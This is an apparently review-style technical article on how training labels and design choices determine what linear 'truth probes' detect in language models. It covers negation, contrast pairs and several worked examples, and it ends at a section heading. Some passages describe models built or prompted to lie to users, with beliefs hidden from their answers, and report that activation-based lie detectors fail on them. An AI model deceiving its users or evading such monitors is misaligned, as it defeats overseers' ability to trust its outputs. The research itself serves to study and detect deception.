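# How Labeling Design Determines What a Truth Probe Detects in a Language Model

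## What a probe learns from its labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. The network stays fixed during this training. A truth probe, a common type used with large language models, takes a model's internal state while the model processes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and returns a score meant to show whether the statement is true. How researchers choose and label the training examples largely determines whether the score tracks truth or something that merely went along with truth in those examples.

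### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position using information from only that position and earlier ones. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

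Information in the model moves only from earlier words to later ones, so it matters where a probe reads. In "The earth is round", the activation at "The" cannot contain anything about the shape of the earth, while the one at "round" has received information from the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, read the last word for this reason. They also chose late layers, guessing that a model would compute whether a sentence is true only after processing its grammar and meaning. That guess may not hold in general, because Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a probe on every layer and found that probes on the middle layers generalized better than those on the late ones.

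Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they applied them to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. They pointed out that a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Their probes still did better with depth because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. A successful probe therefore shows that a property is easy to read off at that point, but not that the network goes on to use it.

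A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant: score = w·h + b. Two ways of choosing the weights w are common in this literature. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts w and b until p is as close as possible to 1 on examples labeled true and to 0 on examples labeled false. The difference-of-means method computes w directly by subtracting the average activation of the false examples from that of the true examples, so w points from the false average to the true one. If the true average were (3, 1) and the false average were (1, 1), w would be (2, 0), and the probe would ignore the second number in each activation.

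Most results in the field are reported as an AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Swapping the labels turns 0.75 into 0.25, so a probe far below 0.5 still carries information, but its ranking is reversed. AUROC also doesn't depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false". With a cutoff at 0.5, this probe classifies two of the four statements correctly, the accuracy expected from guessing, even though its AUROC is 0.75.

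### Why not just ask the model?

Researchers usually build truth probes because a model's output can differ from what the model encodes. The model may repeat a popular misconception, or it may have learned in training that raters prefer a false answer. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of recovering what a model represents about the world when nobody can rely on its output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the worry that a method meant to find a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, will instead find a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. A probe trained on human labels runs this risk wherever the humans are wrong.

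There is evidence of a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs, but the size of the gap is disputed. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong against a reference. The researchers defined knowledge of a question as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They then compared a linear probe's scores with scores based only on the model's output probabilities. The probe ranked answers better in all three models, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

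Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model (0.6 billion parameters) whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's output scores for YES and NO already ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, so the probe's high score is not enough to show that the activations held knowledge missing from the output. The model always answered YES because its bias toward that answer kept the gap above the cutoff for every conclusion. Fitting a single correction to the cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

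A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, since they compared rankings, not verdicts. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. So some of the knowledge that seems hidden in such a gap may be detectable from the text itself, and researchers should compare a probe with the best prediction they can make from the output, not just with the answer the model gave.

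### One label, many properties

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use the question "Are cats mammals?" as an example. Suppose a researcher attaches "Yes" and labels the result 1. At least six properties would earn the same label:

- Truth in the world: cats are mammals.
- The model's belief, meaning what its own computation treats as true. This parts from truth wherever the model has picked up something false.
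- What people commonly say. "Humans have five senses" appears in many textbooks, and in one early probing dataset, but is not straightforwardly true.
- Probable wording. Text about cats and mammals is common, and a model may favor "Yes" over "No" whatever the question, as the small model above did.
- Answer confidence, or how strongly the model is committed to the answer. Models are often confident and wrong.
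- The prescribed answer, the one that the task or instruction calls for. If the prompt tells the model to lie, this becomes "No" while the truth stays where it was.

The label could stand for any of these. Levinstein and Herrmann write that the probe is "learning to predict the label, not the actual truth-value". If some labels are wrong, a probe that detects what is commonly believed may even score higher than one that detects truth.

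A probe is trained only on activations and labels. If two properties agree on every training example, their labels are identical, so training minimizes the same error and produces the same weights. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on those examples are therefore the same probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and illustrates it with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. If the training data includes only allies, the truth and the prescribed answer never differ. The resulting probe may follow either property or a blend of the two, and more data from allies will not show which.

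Testing a probe on a random held-out portion of the same data does not reveal which property it has learned, because the candidate properties agree there too. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on photographs in which every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. The classifier can pass any test made of similar photographs and still call a cow on a beach a camel. A test case on which the candidate properties disagree exposes the error. It is better still to use a crossed design, in which two properties vary independently in the training data, so that neither predicts the other.

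A dataset cannot realistically cover every combination of properties, however. Six yes-or-no properties make 64 combinations, and some are impossible to collect, since a researcher cannot label a statement as true if nobody can verify it. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that better datasets can stop some properties from correlating with truth (negation is an easy one) but never all of them, because the labels must be undisputed, which limits the data to well-known facts.

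Some of the separations are practical, and researchers have begun to test them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines answer confidence.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tests whether a probe ranks items by truth better than a model's own confidence does, using the half of the items on which each of fifteen models is most confident. On a standard collection of simple true and false statements, a logistic probe outperformed confidence for all fifteen models, and a difference-of-means probe did so for eleven. On datasets where confident answers were right 74% to 83% of the time, confidence was already a good guide to truth, and the probes added little.

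Separating belief from output is harder, because the researcher needs to know what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning and contradict what they tell the user. Activation-based lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters, such as conspiracy theorists, who reject plain facts. Many of the eight probes they tested also failed in this setting.

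### Control tasks

Aliasing concerns which property a probe reads, but a probe may also read no such property and simply learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17. ELMo cannot represent these tags because Hewitt and Liang invented them after it was trained, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

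A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe could learn even random tags well, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Higher selectivity is one good reason to prefer linear probes.

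*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random control task is unlike language and rather trivial, because "love", for example, has a single tag in the task but can be a noun or a verb in real English. Newer controls fit the problem more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position in the text, so that a probe cannot gain selectivity by recognizing the position.

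A truth probe can pass a selectivity test without detecting truth. For example, a probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed would pass easily if the model encodes what people commonly believe. Villuri and colleagues therefore compare their probe with predictions made without the model's activations. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.76 and a separate text encoder gave 0.64, compared with 0.96 for the probe.

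### When a representation counts as a belief

Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly might not be detecting a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for belief representations, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

The first criterion is accuracy, which means the probe should be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires that the probe give opposite results for a statement and its negation, give the same result for paraphrases, and also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for cities, numbers and every other subject. The last criterion, use, requires that the model draw on the representation when it computes its output. A researcher can test this by editing the activation.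 If pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the model was using the representation.

Accuracy alone fails because of aliasing. Coherence alone is too weak, since the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also sum to one. An analogy from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper best shows why use matters. Someone makes excellent stock forecasts by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts draw only on the uncle's information, but his own trades show that he doesn't believe them. Likewise, a probe can use a model's information to make accurate predictions that the model doesn't believe. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any representation in current models meets all four criteria.

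Truth labels put pressure on accuracy only. A consistency rule puts pressure on one part of coherence. Uniformity and use need tests of their own after training, whatever the labels were. Within those limits, researchers have tried five main designs:

| Design | What gets a label | Who or what supplies it | With the cat question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement labels | A statement, as true or false | People or reference tables | "Cats are mammals": true |
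| Contrast pairs | Two copies of a question with opposite answers attached | People or reference answers | "Yes" copy: true; "No" copy: false |
| Consistency without labels | Nothing; the scores for the two copies must sum to one and be decisive | A rule in the training objective | The same two copies, unlabeled |
| Correctness labels | The model's own answer, as right or wrong | A reference answer, often with another model as judge | The model replies "Yes": right |
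| Instruction labels | The prompt, as honest or deceptive | Whoever wrote the instruction | "Answer truthfully": honest |

Statement labels, labeled contrast pairs and correctness labels all require someone to know the right answer, so they can only be used for questions people can already answer. The consistency rule mostly avoids this limit because it needs only a few known answers, to decide which end of its scale means "true". Instruction labels also avoid it, but they record what the model was told to do, which is not always what it does.

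## True/false labels on statements

In the simplest design, researchers label written statements true or false and train the probe on the model's activation at the end of each one. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. They built the statements for five topics from tables. In a table of chemical elements, for example, the hydrogen row gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that at least one checker doubted.

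The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear classifier, and was always tested on a topic it had not trained on. Learning which elements are metals, for example, would not help it classify statements about cities. With LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the probe's average accuracy at the best layer was 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With OPT, an older Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, the average was 71%.

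Several checks suggest that the probe was using information inside OPT. The same probe scored 54% on vectors from BERT, a separate text encoder, so the wording alone was not enough to predict the labels. OPT also scored 54% when prompted to classify statements after a few labeled examples. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, the probe reached only 62.5% on its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so memorization could not explain the result.

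They also compared the probe with the probability that OPT assigns to a sentence, which depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times higher than it gives "The world is round and rotates". The probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Testing on a new topic changes the subject of the statements but not their form. Almost all the statements were short and affirmative, so "true" and "true and contains no negation" would have earned nearly the same labels. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these negated sentences were true. Across the three layers they read, the probes did as follows:

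| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, affirmative, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Other topics, affirmative | 43–56% |
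| Negated company statements | All topics, affirmative, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

The third row is the most damaging because those probes had been trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on other sentences containing "not", yet they still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a correlate of truth rather than truth itself.

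The 37% in the second row is well below guessing, so those probes were reading something relevant with the sign reversed.

Azaria and Mitchell tested two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", and the probe correctly gave both low scores because both are false. But a probe that scored every negated sentence as false would have passed the same test. Only true negated sentences could have revealed that flaw.

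### Cleaner statements, and their opposites

Perhaps the statements were part of the trouble. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, thought Azaria and Mitchell's data confusing in places and built new datasets with three aims: a statement should be factual, a model should very likely know whether it is true, and all the statements in a dataset should follow one template on one topic. The variety then lies between datasets, where the researchers control it. Their main datasets were:

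- locations of cities ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine") and the same statements with "not"
- meanings of Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false) and the same statements with "does not mean"
- comparisons of numbers between 51 and 99, with "larger than" in one dataset and "smaller than" in another
- pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or"

*The Geometry of Truth* controls for small correlations in its datasets. For the city statements, it draws each false country in proportion to how often that country appears in the true ones, so that sentences ending in "China" are not true more often than others. For statements joined by "and", it makes each half true independently with probability 1/√2, so that the whole statement is true half the time.

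Before training any probe, Marks and Tegmark applied principal component analysis to the activations. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2, true and false statements separated clearly within each dataset, but the direction from false to true sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion model, the directions for city statements and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and aligned in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion model but aligned in the 70-billion model.

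Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features, one for truth and another that might be for "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Association goes with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones, such as "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on affirmative statements can therefore use either feature or both. Once the training data includes the negated statements, which concern the same cities and add only the word "not", association no longer predicts the label.

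The experiments mostly support this. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalized better than probes trained on city statements alone, although most of the gain was on the other negated dataset and might only reflect exposure to the word "not". Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" comparisons also improved generalization, and this is better evidence because the "smaller than" statements contain no "not" and resemble none of the test sets. In the larger models, probes trained only on these two kinds of comparison were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

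### Truth or probable text

A probe meant to detect truth might instead detect how probable the wording is, which can follow truth closely among statements built from one template. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability LLaMA 2 70B assigns to a statement correlated with the statement's truth at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. Results on those datasets alone therefore can't show whether a probe detects truth or probability.

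Negation reverses the relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlations were −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated Spanish ones.

To test this directly, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to detect probability itself. The probes learned to distinguish text ending in the model's most likely next token from text ending in its 100th most likely, using text with no factual content. They did well on the Spanish statements, where probability and truth nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. Probability therefore cannot explain why other probes succeed on both kinds of dataset.

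The same method cannot rule out every other property that a probe might detect instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark say that because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

The way a truth direction might arise gives some reason to take the "commonly believed" reading seriously. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model needs to register that a statement is false to predict what comes next. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to then call this an old misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced something similar in a single-layer toy model, trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false with false. Separating the two helped the model predict later tokens,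 and a linear truth encoding emerged. If the encoding in large models has the same origin, it tracks whatever distinguishes reliable text from unreliable text. That would usually be truth, but a mistake shared by most reliable sources could also be encoded as true.

### Two ways to choose the direction

The labels alone do not determine the probe, since different training methods can find different directions from the same labeled activations. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with the difference of means, which they call mass-mean probing. A small made-up example shows how the two methods can produce different directions.

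Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0). Another feature, unrelated to truth, adds either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The true statements are then at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the false ones are at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The true average is (1, 0) and the false average is (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But it is a poor classifier because projecting onto it keeps only the first coordinate, which is 0 for both the true statement at (0, −1) and the false one at (0, 1).

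Logistic regression learns the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. This direction classifies the statements perfectly because it tilts away from the truth direction enough to cancel out the other feature.

So the better classifier is not always the better guide to where the model stores truth. Mass-mean probing treats finding the truth direction and classifying statements as separate tasks. It uses the difference of means, θ, as the direction. To classify more data of the same kind, it scores an activation x by θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which statements with the same label differ a lot, which tilts the probe much as logistic regression does. Marks and Tegmark leave Σ out on unfamiliar data,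 where mass-mean probing generalized about as well as logistic regression in the larger models.

The directions differed sharply when Marks and Tegmark used them to change the model's behavior. To find where to intervene, they first gave the model two example statements marked TRUE or FALSE and a third, that Chicago is in Canada, for it to mark. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and recorded how far the answer moved toward TRUE. Apart from those at the city's name and the end of the prompt, the activations that affected the answer were at the statement's last word and the period after it, which are the ones the probes read.

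Next they added the probe's direction to these activations for false Spanish statements that none of the probes had trained on. They scaled the direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means it marked false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. Say the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. An effect of 0.13 moves the average for false statements only to −0.44, while an effect of 0.77 moves it to +0.32, which makes TRUE the more probable answer on average.

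| Training statements | Logistic, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| City locations and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, a logistic probe trained on city statements had almost no effect, while the mass-mean probe trained on the same activations and labels had a large one. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding the opposite statements to the training data helped for cities but hurt for number comparisons, even though the probes trained on both comparisons classified the Spanish statements more accurately. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

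The last row calls for a more cautious conclusion. A mass-mean direction trained on likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model (13 billion parameters), close to the 0.77 from city statements. In the larger model (70 billion), it had a bigger effect than the city direction. The choice of test statements probably explains this. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish sentences, so pushing a sentence toward "probable" may have much the same result as pushing it toward "true". The reverse intervention, making true statements look false, distinguishes truth from probability better. The city direction had an effect of 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.89 in the larger one, compared with 0.54 and 0.27 for the likely-text direction. Repeating the experiment on the negated Spanish statements, where probability and truth are opposed, would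 be a stricter test. The current experiment shows that the model uses these directions when it labels statements true or false, but it is weaker evidence that the directions represent truth.

### Why negation reverses a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a geometry that accounts for most of these results. They found that activations in several models have two truth-related directions, a general one and one that flips between affirmative and negated statements.

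Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving aside everything else in the sentence, the activation is

h = m + τg + τp·q

where m is the average activation, g is the general truth direction and q is the direction that flips. The product τp has a plain meaning. It is +1 whenever the statement without its "not" would be true. "Paris is not in Japan" is true and negated, so τp is −1, which fits the fact that Paris and Japan do not belong together. Marks and Tegmark's "close association" would behave just like q.

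Now train a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements only. With p = +1, true statements average m + g + q and false ones m − g − q, so the probe's direction is proportional to g + q. Among negated statements, true ones average m + g − q and false ones m − g + q. The gap between their scores, true minus false, is

2(g + q)·(g − q) = 2(|g|² − |q|²)

The cross terms cancel, so only the lengths of the two directions matter. If g is longer, the probe still ranks negated statements correctly, but with a smaller gap. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if q is longer, it ranks them backwards.

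Take g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2), and set m to zero. The affirmative-only probe points along (1, 2), and the four kinds of statement score as follows:

| Statement | Activation | Score with (1, 2) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly, by a wide margin, but gets every negated statement wrong. The direction (1, 0) has a smaller margin but classifies all four cases correctly. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, a crossed design for truth and polarity, finds this direction because the contributions of q cancel in both averages.

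Adding a few negated statements to the training data is not enough to correct the probe. If a fraction a of the training statements is affirmative, the difference of means is proportional to g + (2a − 1)q. With the vectors above, a probe trained on 75% affirmative statements points along (1, 1). It scores a true negated statement −1 and a false one +1, so it still ranks false negated statements above true ones. For these vectors, the ranking is correct only if negated statements make up more than 37.5% of the data. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, or about 3%. Their probes were neural networks, which, unlike a difference of means, can treat the two groups differently, so the arithmetic applies to them only loosely. Still, it makes the poor result seem less surprising, and weaker evidence that the model has no general representation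 of truth.

The formula also covers the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers. The affirmative direction g + q and the negated direction g − q point away from each other when q is longer than g, are at right angles when the lengths are equal, and become more closely aligned as g grows longer than q. Whether a probe inverts may therefore depend on which layer it reads. It also seems to depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction and that the direction is more consistent across negation in more capable models.

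*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested the geometry in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative and negated, true and false), estimated the directions on some facts and tested them on others. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually scored false statements higher than true ones. The general direction, which averages the affirmative and negated directions, reached 0.954 on the same negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415 (−1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 a right angle). If g and q are perpendicular, that cosine makes q about 1.6 times as long as g, close to the worked case.

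Vicidomini also paired true and false versions of sentences, mixing affirmative and negated pairs, and found the direction along which the versions differed most. This direction had a cosine of 0.96 with q and only 0.16 with g, so the largest difference between true and false statements in this model is the one that reverses under negation.

Bürger and colleagues used this geometry to build a classifier by adding a second label. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which every training statement carries a truth label and a polarity label. The polarity label is easy to assign, since anyone can see whether a sentence contains "not". Least-squares regression on the truth labels gives one direction, logistic regression on the polarity labels gives another, and a final classifier uses an activation's position along both. Bürger and colleagues report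 that a linear classifier built on this work was right 93.8% of the time in 52 scenarios in which a language model lies.

Crossing truth with polarity removes only one confound, though, and g is general only across the properties that varied in training. If some other direction's correlation with truth reversed between English and French, a probe trained only on English would mix that direction into g, just as the affirmative-only probe mixed in q.

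### Typos, word order and translation

When a probe trained on one kind of text fails on an altered version, the failure alone does not show whether the problem lies in the probe or in the model's representation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by training new probes on the altered text and testing them on text altered in the same way. If even a new probe cannot separate true statements from false ones, the information is missing from the activation it reads or has become much harder to extract.

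They altered the statements in four datasets with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish. For ten models, they used perplexity to measure how unexpected each altered dataset was. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

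On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell steadily as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model. Nearly every model showed this decline, which was barely present in Gemma-3 4B and steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. On exam questions, the decline was about as steep for those the model had answered correctly as for the full set. Translation into French and Spanish lowered AUROC more than perplexity would predict, since the translated sentences were hardly less predictable than the English ones.

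New neural-network probes separated true from false negated statements about as well as they separated the originals, so Haller and colleagues attribute the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported to the trained probe rather than to the representation. Bürger and colleagues' geometry predicts this result, because a probe trained only on negated statements learns g − q, which separates true from false negated statements as cleanly as g + q separates true from false affirmative ones.

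For the other alterations, Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle. But a model that fails to recognize a misspelled name may still encode the fact. Their third method, asking the model whether each statement was true, doesn't settle which explanation is right. The model's answers deteriorated even faster than the probes' performance, which is consistent with both. Mistranslations could also leave some French and Spanish sentences with the wrong label. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning, so the results apply more to damaged or unusual text than to ordinary rewording.

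The text after a statement also affects what a probe detects. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations do very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie comes before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asks the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved the results significantly. When Vicidomini left off the final period, the last token was the answer itself, and true and false statements were slightly separable (average AUROC 0.534) before the first layer had computed anything. With the period, the last token is the same in the true and false versions of a sentence, so a probe has to rely on what the model has carried forward to that token.

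Subject matter has a similar effect. On 45 pairs of common facts, Vicidomini's single direction reached an AUROC of 0.938, close to the 0.989 of a full logistic probe. On a mixture of obscure facts and questions about popular misconceptions, the single direction fell to 0.638 and the full probe to 0.841. Much of the information was still present, but no single direction captured it across such different material. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models hold truth directions at several levels of generality, some shared by all domains and others specific to one. If so, a probe trained on one kind of statement may well find a narrow direction, and its failure on other kinds does not prove that no general direction exists.

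### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes can only classify a statement as true or false. Some statements are not clearly either, such as "France is hexagonal" and "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time", two of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, and researchers usually leave them out. Marks and Tegmark adapted a set of general claims that people had labeled true, false or neither, and kept only those that every labeler had called true or every labeler had called false. This makes the training data cleaner, but a probe used outside the laboratory will also be applied to the kind of statement that was left out.

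Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on sentences that OPT generated. Three judges labeled 245 of them and agreed almost every time, but some of the labels are doubtful. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, although it is true in winter. The probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true, while the judges had labeled just under half true. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probe was accepting anything that sounded plausible. They used some of the sentences to choose a higher cutoff, which for the best layer rose from 0.5 to about 0.88. Accuracy on the remaining sentences was then 71%, compared with 64% at the old cutoff.

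Moving a two-way probe's cutoff cannot solve the underlying problem, because a score near the middle could mean that the statement is vague, that it is a matter of opinion, or that the model lacks the relevant information. Such statements also may not score near the middle, because the probe's training did not determine where they would fall.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third label for statements that are neither true nor false. A probe with three labels can learn a separate score for each, so a low score on "true" is not enough to classify a statement as false. Researchers can also test whether truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, an assumption built into a two-way linear probe.

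The third label, "neither", has its own aliasing problem because opinions, vague claims and sentences about invented things tend to be worded differently from plain facts. A probe could learn to predict the label from the wording alone. As with negation, the remedy is a crossed design.

The label "neither" also doesn't cover facts the model hasn't learned. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 64 of 200 factual prompts that Vicidomini gave it, but all 200 facts would be labeled "true" whether or not the model had learned them. A label for "unknown to this model" would require testing the model, and it would vary from one model to the next.

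## Contrast pairs: attaching both answers to each question

A probe trained on single statements must separate truth from everything else that varies between them, such as subject and wording. Contrast pairs, which are two copies of one question with opposite answers attached, remove much of this variation before training begins. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used such pairs to train probes without truth labels, but the pairs work with labels too.

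### Building a pair

The researcher writes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", runs the model on each, and records the activation at the answer. In a model where each word's activation depends only on that word and the ones before it, the two copies have identical activations until the answer.

Burns and colleagues converted ten existing datasets into contrast pairs. For the movie review "I loved this movie", the prompt asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and one copy ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". For a news article, they listed the right topic and a random wrong one in random order, and in some of these pairs one copy ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2".

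The researcher then centers the activations by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" copies from each of them, and does the same for the "No" copies. (Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, which they considered less essential.) Subtracting each "No" activation from the matching "Yes" activation gives one difference per question.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The first reflects what the question is about, the second reflects the answer word, and the third is 1 if the copy is true and −1 if it is false.

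| Copy | Activation | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 3, 1) | (1.5, 0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (5, −3, −1) | (1.5, 0, −1) |
| Is Paris in Japan? Yes | (2, 3, −1) | (−1.5, 0, −1) |
| Is Paris in Japan? No | (2, −3, 1) | (−1.5, 0, 1) |

The average is (3.5, 3, 0) for the "Yes" copies and (3.5, −3, 0) for the "No" copies. After centering, the difference is (0, 0, 2) for the cat question and (0, 0, −2) for the Paris question. The subject cancels because both copies share it, and centering removes the answer word. Without centering, the differences would be (0, 6, 2) and (0, 6, −2), and the answer word would contribute three times as much as truth.

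### What is left besides truth

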